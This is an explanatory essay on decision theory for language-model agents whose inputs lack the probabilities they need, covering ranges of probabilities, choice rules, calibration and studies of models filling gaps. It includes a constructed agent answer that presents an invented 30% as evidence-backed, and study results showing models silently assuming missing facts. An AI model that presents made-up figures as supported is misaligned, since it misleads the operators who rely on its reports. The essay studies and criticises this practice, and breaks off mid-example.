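# Invented probabilities in language models' decisions

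## When do evidence and payoffs leave a probability open?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text how to produce more of it. Developers now connect these models to tools that let them change files, send messages or run commands, and call the result an agent. An agent has to choose between actions whose results it cannot foresee. One common way is to assign each result a probability, weigh the results by those probabilities, and take the action that comes out best. Sometimes the model's input contains the probabilities, or enough information to work them out. When it contains neither, the model may write down a specific figure anyway, such as a 30% chance of failure, and base its decision on this invented probability.

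A probability is invented when the evidence doesn't support it. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, has tools for checking this and for working out from the payoffs whether the invention does any harm.

### Known odds

An agent that maintains a piece of software might receive an alert about a possible fault in that morning's release. It can roll the software back to the previous version or leave the release in place. Rolling back loses 40 units (of work, for example) whether or not the fault is real. Leaving the release in place loses nothing if the alert is false and 100 units if the fault is real.

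A probability model assigns a probability to every outcome that matters to a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the usual conditions: every probability lies between 0 and 1, anything certain has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible things happens is the sum of their probabilities. Only two outcomes matter in the rollback case, a fault and no fault. If the probability of a fault is p, the probability of no fault is 1 − p, so p determines the whole model.

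The expected value of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Because the payoffs here are all losses, expected loss is simpler to use. Rolling back has an expected loss of 40 whatever p is. Leaving the release in place has an expected loss of 100 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 100p. The two are equal when p is 0.4. This is the decision threshold, the probability at which two actions have equal expected value. The agent does better on average by rolling back when p is above 0.4 and by leaving the release in place when p is below it. In any choice of this form, the threshold is the loss from the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

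If the agent knows p, it faces what economists call risk, where the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known, as with a roulette wheel. In his lecture notes, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, the engineer Osvaldo Simeone (2026) shows that an agent which knows the odds and cares only about its average payoff can discard its observations once it has used them to work out the probability of each state of the world. For the rollback decision, the agent doesn't even need the exact probability. It only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.4, so 0.1 and 0.35 lead to the same action.

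### Unknown odds

Suppose the agent does not know p. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the classic illustration. There are two urns, each with 100 balls. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The other also holds only red and black balls, but you don't know how many of each. You win a prize if you draw a red ball. Which urn would you rather draw from? Which would you choose if the prize were for black?

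Many people pick the 50–50 urn both times. If a person's choices reflect probabilities, preferring the known urn for red means that the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half, and preferring it for black means the same for black. But the two chances must add up to one, so, as Ellsberg pointed out, no probability for the unknown urn fits both choices. He held that the behaviour was deliberate and orderly, and that one could not infer even approximate probabilities from it. The "Savage axioms" of his title are the statistician Leonard Savage's rules of consistent choice; anyone who obeys them acts as if maximising expected value under a single probability model.

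Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous, a term that now means uncertainty in which the odds themselves are unknown. There is some doubt about how common the preference for known odds is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which it was rarer than textbooks suggest. It also cites a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers the bet could have rigged the urn. Either way, the description of the urn fixes only a range of probabilities.

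Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of red is one third, which is plain risk, but the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The set of all probability models that the evidence allows is called a credal set. Philosophers sometimes picture it as a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. Here the members all agree about red and differ about blue. They also agree that the chances of blue and yellow sum to 2/3, so a member who gives blue 0.5 must give yellow about 0.17. Two separate ranges for blue and yellow would lose that information. The rollback case has only two outcomes, so a range for p describes its credal set completely.

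### How data can stop at a range

Urns are artificial, and in practice ranges often come from missing data. Suppose the agent has a record of 100 earlier releases that set off the same alert, and that it can reasonably treat the present release as a random draw from that record. Engineers checked 45 of the 100 and found a real fault in 5 and none in the other 40. Nobody checked the remaining 55.

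If all 55 unchecked releases were sound, 5 in 100 had a fault. If all 55 were faulty, 60 in 100 did. The evidence therefore bounds p between 0.05 and 0.6. Written out, with q for the unknown share of faults among the unchecked releases:

p = (5/45) × 0.45 + q × 0.55 = 0.05 + 0.55q

Since q can be anywhere from 0 to 1, p can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6. The width of that range, 0.55, is the share of the record that nobody checked.

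This is a small case of partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski has studied since the late 1980s. A quantity is partially identified when the data and the assumptions one is willing to make rule out some of its possible values but leave a range rather than a single value. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary sampling error. If the agent had 10,000 past releases and engineers had still left 55% of them unchecked, the range would be just as wide. More data of the same sort would not narrow it, so the agent would need better data.

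The decision is open because 55 releases were not checked, not because the sample is small. Suppose the 45 checked releases were a random sample of all releases that set off this alert. By a standard bound that Simeone uses to build credal sets from small samples, the true fault rate would lie within about 0.22 of the observed 0.11, with 95% confidence. Even the top of that range, 0.33, is below the threshold, so the agent could decide. With 4,500 checked releases, the margin would shrink to about 0.02.

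If we assume that the unchecked releases resemble the checked ones, the range narrows to a single value, p = 0.11 (5 faults in 45). Statisticians then say that the data are "missing at random". The assumption is sometimes fair, but it could easily be wrong here, since a fault that crashes a server can also destroy the log an engineer would need to check it. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, complain that researchers make this assumption by habit in settings where they have little reason to believe it. Manski calls exact conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude", and he thinks scientists draw them because journals and the public reward definite answers.

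An agent can make assumptions that narrow the range for p without reducing it to a single value. By the formula above, p reaches 0.4 only if q reaches about 0.64, so rolling back is the better choice only if at least about 64% of the unchecked releases were faulty, against 11% of the checked ones. The agent may know enough about the engineers' habits to rule that out. If it can say that the unchecked releases were at most five times as likely to be faulty as the checked ones, then q is at most 0.56 and p at most 0.36, and it can decide against rolling back without choosing a value for p. As Manski insists, though, the stronger an assumption is, the less credible the conclusions that depend on it.

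### Choosing with only a range

Suppose the agent has no such knowledge and is left with a range of 0.05 to 0.6. The threshold of 0.4 lies inside this range, so a rollback is the better choice under some of the allowed probability models, and leaving the release in place is better under others. Such a decision is underdetermined, meaning that several probability models fit the evidence but lead to different actions.

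A neutral guess doesn't settle the decision, because there are several neutral guesses and they can lead to different actions. Setting p = 0.5 is neutral between fault and no fault. The expected loss from leaving the release in place is then 50, so the agent should roll back. The midpoint of the range, 0.325, is neutral between the allowed values of p and gives an expected loss of 32.5, so the agent should leave the release in place. Both figures fit the evidence, and neither is a better expression of ignorance. If anything, 0.5 is the odder choice, since an agent with no record at all would give the same figure.

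Manski's own approach avoids the guess and starts by eliminating dominated actions. One action dominates another if it does at least as well in every state that the evidence allows, and better in at least one. Suppose the agent could also roll back by hand at a cost of 55. The automatic rollback costs 40, which is better for every value of p, so the agent can rule out the manual one without knowing anything about faults. Decision theorists largely agree on this step.

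Neither of the remaining actions dominates the other. Leaving the release in place has an expected loss of 5 at one end of the range and 60 at the other, while rolling back has an expected loss of 40 throughout. Dominitz and Manski say that theory offers reasonable rules for choosing in this case but no best one, and they discuss three such rules.

The oldest rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent spreads a subjective probability distribution over the unknown, here the possible values of p, and picks the action with the best average utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and here it is the loss with its sign reversed. Because expected loss rises in a straight line with p, only the distribution's mean matters. An even spread from 0.05 to 0.6 has a mean of 0.325, so the agent would not roll back, but it would if the spread leaned towards the top of the range. The rule works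 well once the agent has a distribution, but the record does not supply one.

To apply maximin, the agent finds, for each action, the worst expected result that the evidence allows, then takes the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst expected loss is 40 from rolling back and 60 from leaving the release in place, so the agent rolls back.

An action's regret is how much worse its expected loss is than that of the best action. Minimax regret picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. If p is 0.6, leaving the release in place has an expected loss of 60, compared with 40 for a rollback, so its regret is 20. If p is 0.05, rolling back has an expected loss of 40, compared with 5 for leaving the release in place, so its regret is 35. Leaving the release in place has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule picks it.

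| Way of choosing | Figure for rolling back | Figure for leaving in place | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at p = 0.5 | 40 | 50 | Roll back |
| Expected loss at the midpoint, p = 0.325 | 40 | 32.5 | Leave |
| Expected loss if data are missing at random, p = 0.11 | 40 | 11 | Leave |
| Worst-case expected loss (maximin) | 40 | 60 | Roll back |
| Maximum expected regret (minimax regret) | 35 | 20 | Leave |

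With two actions and losses of this form, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as the midpoint, because the maximum regret of leaving the release in place exceeds that of rolling back exactly when the middle of the range lies above the threshold. An agent can therefore make this choice without claiming that the probability of a fault is 0.325.

Minimax regret also depends on what counts as a possible state of the world. The figures of 20 and 35 treat each allowed value of p as a state, as is usual in econometrics. If the agent instead treats "fault" and "no fault" as the states and ignores the record, leaving the release in place has a regret of 60 if there is a fault, and rolling back has a regret of 40 if there is none. The minimax-regret choice then changes to rolling back. In Dominitz and Manski's view, decision makers apply their intelligence when they specify these states.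 They can go wrong either by claiming to know more than the evidence shows or by discarding credible evidence.

If the software runs on many servers and the losses scale with the number affected, the agent could also roll back only some of them. Manski derives the split that minimises maximum regret for choices of this kind. In the rollback case, the agent would roll back 20/55 of the servers, or about 36%, which lowers the maximum regret to about 13. Under maximin, the agent would still roll back all of them.

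### When the gap does not matter

The disagreement depends on where the threshold falls relative to the bounds on p. If engineers had instead found 45 faulty releases and 20 sound ones and left 35 unchecked, the bounds would be 0.45 and 0.8. The range would still be wide, at 0.35 compared with 0.55 before. But the expected loss from leaving the release in place would be between 45 and 80, and the loss from a rollback would still be 40. The rollback would therefore be better at every probability in the range. The agent could decide and give its reasons without a point estimate, and any estimate within the range would lead to the same action.

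Payoffs, like evidence, can settle a decision, even when the probability itself remains very uncertain. Suppose the probability still ranges from 0.05 to 0.6, but a rollback now costs 70. The threshold rises to 0.7, above the whole range, so the agent should leave the release alone. If a rollback costs 3, the threshold is 0.03, below the whole range, and the agent should roll back. We therefore can't tell from the evidence alone whether a made-up probability will change what an agent does.

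Adding an option can have the same effect. Simeone notes that an agent's possible actions may include abstaining or handing the decision to a person. Suppose the agent can have an engineer inspect the release before any damage occurs, which adds 5 to the loss, and will then roll back only if the fault is real. The expected loss is 5 + 40p, which runs from 7 to 29 over the original range. This is lower than the loss from an immediate rollback for every allowed p, and lower than the expected loss from leaving the release in place unless p is below about 0.08. Inspection is now the best choice under fifty-fifty, the midpoint, maximin and minimax regret. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because I chose the 5 for the example, and inspection would do worse if it added more to the loss.

 

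### What makes a probability invented

The original case, with its range from 0.05 to 0.6 and no inspection on offer, is the one in which a made-up number can do the most damage. An invented probability is a specific probability or distribution that neither the input nor identifiable background knowledge supports, and that the model presents as if they did. Here is a constructed example of an agent's answer, written for illustration:

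> The alert pattern suggests about a 30% chance that the fault is real. Leaving the release in place therefore has an expected loss of 30, against 40 for a rollback. I will leave it in place.

The arithmetic is right, and the action is defensible because minimax regret also recommends it. The 30% lies inside the range and might be close to the truth. But nothing in the alert or the record favours 30% over 45%, and 45% would have reversed the decision. An operator who reads the answer will think the agent has evidence that the fault's probability is safely below the threshold, when it has none.

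Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must always have some precise probability of its own, but the definition does not depend on the outcome, because it concerns what the agent presents as supported. The philosopher Isaac Levi, in a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, described cases in which a clear-headed look at the evidence shows that "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary". The 30% is arbitrary in just this way. Had the agent said that it was taking the midpoint of the range for want of anything better, its 0.325 would have been no better supported, but it would not have been an invented probability, because the operator could see where it came from and object. A second constructed answer reaches the same action with no point estimate at all:

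> The records are consistent with anything from a 5% to a 60% chance of a fault, and rolling back is the better choice above 40%. I am leaving the release in place because its expected result is at most 20 worse than that of the better choice, while a rollback's could be 35 worse. If you care more about the worst case, a rollback is the better option.

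## When is a probability that is not in the input still justified?

An agent can have good reason to use a probability that is not in its input. It may have calculated it from others in the input, or it may have relevant knowledge from elsewhere. The 30% in the rollback example was neither calculated from the input nor based on outside knowledge.

### Calculation, background knowledge and invention

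Suppose an agent has to decide whether to scrap a part that a sensor has flagged. According to the input, 2% of the parts from the production line are defective, and the sensor flags 90% of the defective parts and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 parts, 20 are defective, and the sensor flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound parts. So 18 of the 67 flagged parts are defective, or about 27%. That figure isn't in the input, but anyone with the input can repeat the calculation and get the same answer.

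Other figures come from background knowledge. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how likely a smoker is to develop cancer in their lifetime. Nothing in the question determines the answer, but a doctor who knows the research might say about 20%. A language model's training text includes much of the same research, so its answer may have the same basis.

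Suppose someone asks a model how likely a supplier's delivery next week is to be late, and gives only the supplier's name. If the name is unfamiliar, the model has only general knowledge about suppliers, which makes 0.1% and 99% poor answers but gives no reason to prefer 20% to 35%. A model that answers "35%" without comment has invented the figure. The boundary between justified and invented figures is not sharp, because general knowledge nearly always rules something out, but any detail beyond what that knowledge supports is invented.

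### Calibration and the single case

A user who can't trace where a probability came from can still check how accurate its source has been. A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases. For example, when a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.45, its answers should be right about 45 times in 100 (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*).

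The Brier score is a common overall measure of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Suppose 100 deliveries are due, 50 from overseas and 50 from domestic suppliers. In the end, 25 of the overseas deliveries and 5 of the domestic ones are late. Here is how four ways of forecasting would have done:

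| Way of forecasting | Chance of lateness, overseas | Chance of lateness, domestic | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | 30% | 30% | Yes | 0.21 |
| Rate by origin | 50% | 10% | Yes | 0.17 |
| By origin, too high for overseas | 70% | 10% | No | 0.19 |
| Always fifty-fifty | 50% | 50% | No | 0.25 |

A forecaster who gives every delivery the overall 30% chance of being late is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 deliveries were late, but can't tell a risky delivery from a safe one. The Brier score also improves when a forecaster tells them apart, so the forecaster who exaggerates the overseas risk gets a better score than the calibrated one who ignores it.

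For the next overseas delivery, the overall rate gives a 30% chance of being late and the rate by origin gives 50%. Both methods were perfectly calibrated on the same 100 deliveries, but they lead to different actions if the decision threshold is 0.4, and calibration alone can't determine which to follow. The outcome can't determine it either, because no single outcome can contradict a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the delivery is late, the squared errors are 0.49 for the overall rate, 0.25 for the rate by origin and 0.09 for the exaggerated 70%, so the miscalibrated figure has the smallest error.

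An invented probability can also go unnoticed in a forecaster's good record, because making up one in 100 changes the average Brier score by at most 0.01.

Calibration gives some support to a new figure when the new case resembles the old ones. That resemblance is an assumption, like the assumption that unchecked releases resemble checked ones, and it can fail in the same way, for example if there is a strike at the port. Language models also often have a poor calibration record. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors that varied widely, up to 44%. Their tests concerned confidence in answers to questions, where the truth is easy to check. An agent that makes a one-off decision may leave no record of whether its probability was any good.

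### Does every choice reveal a probability?

According to one influential view, a probability needs much less support than this. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed in the 1920s that we measure a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. If a ticket pays £1 when the delivery is late, someone who values the ticket at exactly 30p has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.3 that the delivery will be late.

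The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that if such prices break the rules of probability, you can be made to lose money whatever happens. If you would pay 50p for the ticket on "late" and 60p for a similar ticket on "on time", someone can sell you both for £1.10, and you will collect only £1 either way. Savage's theorem, mentioned earlier, extends the idea from bets to choices in general.

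On this view, an agent that acts can't really avoid having a probability. If it leaves the release in place, it acts as if the chance of a fault were below the threshold, whether or not it says so. It might as well state its best guess so that others can criticise it. The evidence doesn't have to rule out every other guess, because two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different credences, provided each person's credences are consistent with one another.

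This view justifies less than it seems to. A single choice shows only whether a credence is above or below the threshold. Leaving the release in place is consistent with a credence of 0.39, 0.3 or 0.01, and an observer would need many choices at different stakes to narrow it down to 0.3. Savage's theorem applies to agents whose preferences satisfy all his axioms, and it provides a probability that represents their choices. It doesn't follow that the agent consulted that probability, or that a figure a model states when asked is a belief. Even if we accept the view in full, it entitles an agent to say "my guess is 30%" but not that the alert pattern suggests 30%.

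### Refusing to name one number

Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley denied that a rational agent must always have one precise credence. In Walley's version, a person has two prices for the £1 ticket. They might buy it at 20p or less, sell it at 60p or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can exploit this person in the way de Finetti described. Selling the "late" ticket at 60p amounts to buying the "on time" ticket at 40p, so the person would pay at most 60p for a pair of tickets that is sure to return £1.

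In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley defends using a set of probability models. He thinks it is too demanding to require a fully precise probability whatever the evidence. When uncertainty is severe, he argues, being rational may only mean ruling out some options. He also worries that precise figures encourage people to look for the optimal action when they have no assurance that the figures are right.

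Theorists disagree about which options to rule out. Suppose the chance that a delivery is late could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and there are three bets. One pays £10 if the delivery is late, another pays £10 if it is on time, and the third pays £4 regardless. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best under at least one probability in the set. This rules out the sure £4, because at every probability one of the other bets is worth at least £5. Walley favoured a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it under every probability in the set. His rule would allow the £4, because each of the other bets is worth only £3 at one end of the range.

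When an agent is forced to choose, its choice shows only what it does when forced. A precise Bayesian would say the choice also shows which way the agent leans. A small change to one option can help distinguish a lack of preference from a precise tie. Suppose an agent can't choose between two suppliers it knows little about, and one of them then takes £1 off a £10,000 order. If the agent had judged the two exactly equal in expected value, the £1 should decide the matter. If it simply can't say which supplier is more likely to deliver late, which is different from judging the odds to be fifty-fifty, the £1 needn't make any difference. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening.

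A fair objection to ranges is that 0.2 to 0.6 may be as arbitrary as 0.3. In the rollback example, the ends of the range came from counting checked and unchecked releases. Ends that come from a vague impression are guesses, and a language model can invent them as easily as a single number. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that a range with somewhat arbitrary ends still adds less unsupported detail than a single number does. Averaging over the range doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because the evidence doesn't supply the weights, as the rollback record showed.

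### A number and how firmly to hold it

Some evidence supports using precise numbers. In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, rounding the best forecasters' probabilities to the nearest tenth made their scores measurably worse, so the finer detail carried information. The same rounding did not detectably worsen other forecasters' scores, though the tests may have been too weak to detect a small effect.

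This suggests a compromise in which the agent reports its exact figure along with how easily new evidence would change it, which forecasters call its resilience. For the supplier it might say "35%, but one look at their delivery history could take me to 5% or 80%". The reader keeps whatever information is in the 35% and also learns not to rely on it. A precise Bayesian can accept this without giving up single credences, since the 5% and the 80% are predictions about what the credence will become.

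The compromise works well for people who know how their own estimates tend to move. For a language model, it adds a second claim that needs support, because a model that can invent the 35% can also invent the 5% and the 80%. The second claim is easier to check, since one can show the model the delivery history and see how its figure changes.

The form of a number also matters, because people read round and exact numbers differently. According to linguistic research reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues, listeners usually take multiples of five as approximations, but infer from a figure such as 52 that the speaker has grounds for not saying 50. Speakers also use round numbers when they don't know the exact value and want to commit themselves less. A midpoint of 32.5% therefore looks better founded than 30%, even if no more evidence supports it. Ulmer and colleagues warn that numbers can suggest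 unwarranted precision, especially when they come from machines. Using words instead doesn't remove the problem, because in studies they cite, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

### Why fifty-fifty is not a safe default

If an agent knows nothing, it may seem modest to say fifty-fifty. That answer follows the principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace. In *The Principles of Probability*, the mathematician Jason Swanson (2024) says roughly that if we are equally ignorant about two possibilities, we should give them the same probability. He notes that the principle has a history of apparent paradoxes.

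Assigning equal probabilities to the possibilities gives different answers depending on how they are divided. Suppose a nightly job has failed and the cause is either the network, the disk or the code. The network gets a probability of a half if the choice is between "network" and "not network", a third if the agent counts all three causes, and a quarter if it splits the code into two modules. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent would treat the network as the cause only under the first division. If it asks the yes-or-no question about each of the three causes in turn, it gives each a half, and the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

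Quantities that vary continuously cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent has to copy 120 gigabytes within two hours, and its only information is that the connection will run at a constant speed somewhere between 40 and 120 gigabytes an hour. The copy will finish in time if the speed is at least 60, so if all speeds in the range are equally likely, the chance of success is 60/80, or 75%. But the same range of speeds means the copy will take between one and three hours, and if all durations are equally likely, the chance of success is 50%. The agent can't make both assumptions, because spreading probability evenly over speeds spreads it unevenly over durations.

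Swanson argues that these difficulties come from the lack of a rigorous formulation, and he provides one within a formal system of inductive logic. His formulation may well remove the contradictions, but an agent would still have to set out the possibilities and what it knows about them before applying the principle, and the disagreement in the examples above starts at that step. Fifty-fifty is well founded for a fair coin because its two sides are physically alike, but "network" and "not the network" have no comparable similarity.

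### Guesses that turned out to be useful

A model's figures may still have value when they look unsupported. Nafar and colleagues tested such figures against known values from 80 published Bayesian networks, in fields from healthcare to finance. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The researchers removed the numbers from the tables, asked language models to fill them in from descriptions of the variables, and measured how far the resulting distributions were from the originals.

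When the researchers asked about each outcome separately, all five ordinary models came closer to the original values than a uniform distribution did, though not always by a statistically clear margin. Two models built for longer reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than their ordinary counterparts. As a control, the researchers swapped the variables' names at random, so that a question about smoking and lung cancer might become one about construction time and lung cancer. The models' answers then became little better than random numbers. The models must therefore have based their earlier answers on what the variables meant, which is good evidence that they used background knowledge.

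The guesses helped most as a starting point when there were only 3 to 30 samples; with 10,000, the data alone did best. The researchers treated each guess as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations and added the real ones. Suppose a model's guess is 20%, we count that as ten observations, and the event then happens in 3 of 5 real cases. The guess contributes 2 events out of 10, so the combined estimate is 5 out of 15, or 33%, compared with 60% from the data alone.

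There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The networks were public, so the models may have seen them in training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The models also failed to beat the simple baselines on a network for predicting dust explosions in factories. Nafar and colleagues say that doing better than a uniform distribution doesn't make the figures fit for safety-critical use, where people should treat them as initial estimates. Their main prompt asked for a "best guess" and warned that the information was limited, which a user who sees only the number wouldn't know.

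Good decisions do not always require accurate probabilities. *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) describes a simulated coding agent that can be in any of 46 states and has to choose a move in each. Claude Opus 5.5 was given a one-page description of the task and estimated how likely each move was to lead to each outcome. A standard algorithm then calculated the best moves from those estimates. The resulting agent took an average of 29.94 minutes per task, the same as with the true probabilities. When Claude models chose the moves themselves, the average was 32.96 minutes with quick judgments and 32.21 with reasoning, although an older model made the reasoned choices.

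Decisions based on a model's estimates were better than the models' direct choices. But Claude had also written the simulated world, including its probabilities, and a model from the same family may well guess such numbers more easily than the failure rates of real software.

Equal results don't show that the estimates were accurate, either. As in the rollback case, an error matters only if a decision threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability. Vatsa and Eiers prove this for final choices between actions with fixed losses. In their example, a software test has failed, and b is the probability that the failure is a real fault. The agent has three possible actions, so there are two thresholds. Ignoring the failure loses two hours if the fault is real, undoing the change loses one hour if it isn't, and asking a person takes 15 minutes either way. Ignoring the failure has the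 lowest expected loss when b is below 0.125 (2b < 0.25), and undoing the change does when b is above 0.75 (1 − b < 0.25). Between those values, the agent should ask. If it estimates 0.8 when the truth is 0.7, it undoes the change and loses an expected 18 minutes, three more than asking would take. An agent could therefore invent most of its probabilities and still choose the best action every time, as long as none of them fell on the wrong side of a threshold.

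### How much evidence lies behind a number

When Nafar and colleagues combined guesses with data, they had to decide how many observations a guess was worth, because a probability doesn't contain that information. Philosophers and economists, following John Maynard Keynes, call the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use coins to show that equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. If you begin with no reason to favour any particular bias, the standard formula for the probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This gives 0.5 after one head in two tosses, and also after 20 heads in 40. One more head raises the first estimate to 3/5, or 0.6, but the second only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

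The weight a model gives earlier evidence shows only when new evidence arrives. To measure it, Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models (ones anyone can download) some tosses, either listed one by one or summarized as totals, and then added 16 new ones. If the old and new tosses influence a model's estimate equally, the old evidence is worth 16 observations to that model. If the old tosses count four times as much, it is worth 64.

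An ideal reasoner counts 64 tosses as 64, whether they are written out or summarized. The nine models treated them as between 20 and 53 tosses when they were written out, and as between 9 and 151 when they were summarized. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question also mattered. The largest model treated a summary of 64 tosses as about 9 when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and as 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next one.

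Li and colleagues conclude that these models do not keep a count of the evidence behind a belief but estimate it from the text each time. Results from written reasoning fit this explanation. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they treated the 64 tosses as worth between 58 and 67, whether they saw a summary or the full record. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon were also near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary less weight than the full record.

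The researchers also gave the models a bare probability, presented as a report from a source with a stated record of accuracy. When asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, five of the six models they ran locally gave the report as much weight as 11 to 288 tosses, and the sixth didn't revise the reported probability at all. These were all coin problems, so the result may not extend to other tasks. But it suggests how an invented number could do lasting damage. If an agent writes "30% chance of failure" in its notes and later rereads them, it may hold on to the 30% as though dozens of observations supported it.

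### What would count as support

A probability is most clearly justified when others can trace it to a calculation, a count or a published rate. For the smoker's 20%, that would mean naming the research and the group it covered. The source has to exist and contain the figure, since a model can also make up references. A track record on similar cases can also justify a probability, if the agent says which cases it means and why this one is like them.

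A supported figure should also hold up when the question is reworded. If a model puts the chance of a late delivery at 50% and, when asked separately, the chance of an on-time delivery at 70%, at least one of the figures is wrong. Nafar and colleagues asked about outcomes separately and rescaled the answers to add up to one, which would turn these two into about 42% and 58%. Rescaling makes the numbers usable but hides the inconsistency. Nafar and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made no difference to the overall results across the 80 networks, but individual figures could still have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Stability alone does not justify a figure, since a model that answers 50% to every question is perfectly stable.

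Finally, the agent should disclose the assumptions it used to get from its evidence to a number. If it writes "11%, if the unchecked releases were like the checked ones", the operator can see which assumption to question. For the unfamiliar supplier, where it has no source to cite, the agent could say, "I know nothing about this supplier. I have used 35% as a placeholder, and any figure above 40% would change my recommendation."

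## What do models do when a needed figure is missing?

An agent that lacks a probability can ask for it, work with a range, use a placeholder and say so, or make up a figure without comment. A search found no studies that directly count how often language models make one up, though such a study may exist.

To count invented probabilities, a researcher would need decisions that leave out a probability, prompts that don't ask for one, and access to the model's reasoning. They would then have to check whether the input or published knowledge supports each number in that reasoning. Some research on decisions asks for the probability instead. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), for example, uses prompts that tell a model to work out the expected value of each choice "using your probability". In a worked example from those prompts, the model can pay a fixed cost of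 50 or risk losing 300. If the chance of the loss is 20%, taking the risk has an expected loss of 60, so it is better to pay. The decision threshold is 50/300, or about 17%, so a model that put the chance at 15% would take the risk. Because these prompts ask for a probability, we can't tell whether the model would have supplied one unasked.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments that leave out part of a question and from experiments that offer bets with unknown odds.

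### Filling the gap without saying so

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each one was about. A question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026 they put both versions to five open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Because each question appears in both versions, its difficulty can't explain a difference in errors between the two versions.

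Five models each received 142 incomplete questions, for a total of 710 prompts. They asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time, with little variation between models (31.7% to 35.9%). They answered the other 471 prompts, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

Only 27 of the 471 answers (5.7%) included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing. In the other 444 cases, about 63% of all the incomplete prompts, the model answered as if the question had been complete. Sadi and colleagues found the 27 by searching for particular strings of text, so they may have missed answers that disclosed an assumption in unusual words.

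A reader couldn't rely on the tone of an answer either. The researchers counted an answer as hedged if it used wording such as "I think" or "might", but not if it only said "likely", so the models look somewhat more confident than they would under a looser rule. Models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers when the question was incomplete and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across both versions, hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40.2%), but three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

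The set-up may also have discouraged the models from mentioning missing figures. The researchers told them to answer "accurately and concisely", and switched reasoning off or set it as low as they could. An agent with more room to reason might notice and mention more gaps.

The figure for how often models asked comes from corrected scores. Two people first scored the replies and agreed closely, but both marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later check, which used an AI assistant to flag doubtful cases, reclassified 238 replies to incomplete questions from "answered" to "asked or declined". Only one other reply to those questions is in that category, and it is a response that ran out of space. Without the check, these models would have seemed almost never to ask. Anyone who counts invented probabilities could make a similar mistake, for instance by scoring "I would need the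 fault rate to answer that" as a failure to decide.

Some of the models' unstated assumptions in this study were informed guesses rather than inventions. Almost half of the answers to incomplete questions were right, and some of the shortened questions still strongly suggested one answer. The models may also have recognised some of the questions, which came from public test sets. In those cases, background knowledge supported the guess, even though the model did not say it was guessing.

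The 5.7% is a reason to expect that models will assume missing probabilities without saying so, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do. "This chief" is visibly incomplete, because a reader expects an earlier sentence to have named him. A request to decide whether to roll back a release reads as complete even without a fault rate, so a model may be less likely to notice the gap. Asking may also help less, because an operator may not know the fault rate, whereas a user who forgot to name Geronimo can supply the name at once. On the other hand, a model might take more care over a high-stakes decision than over a trivia question.

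### Working out what to ask for

Before a model can ask for a missing figure, it has to work out which figure it needs. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this skill with problems that lack exactly one necessary fact. In one of their examples, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. Written as an equation, this is

y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

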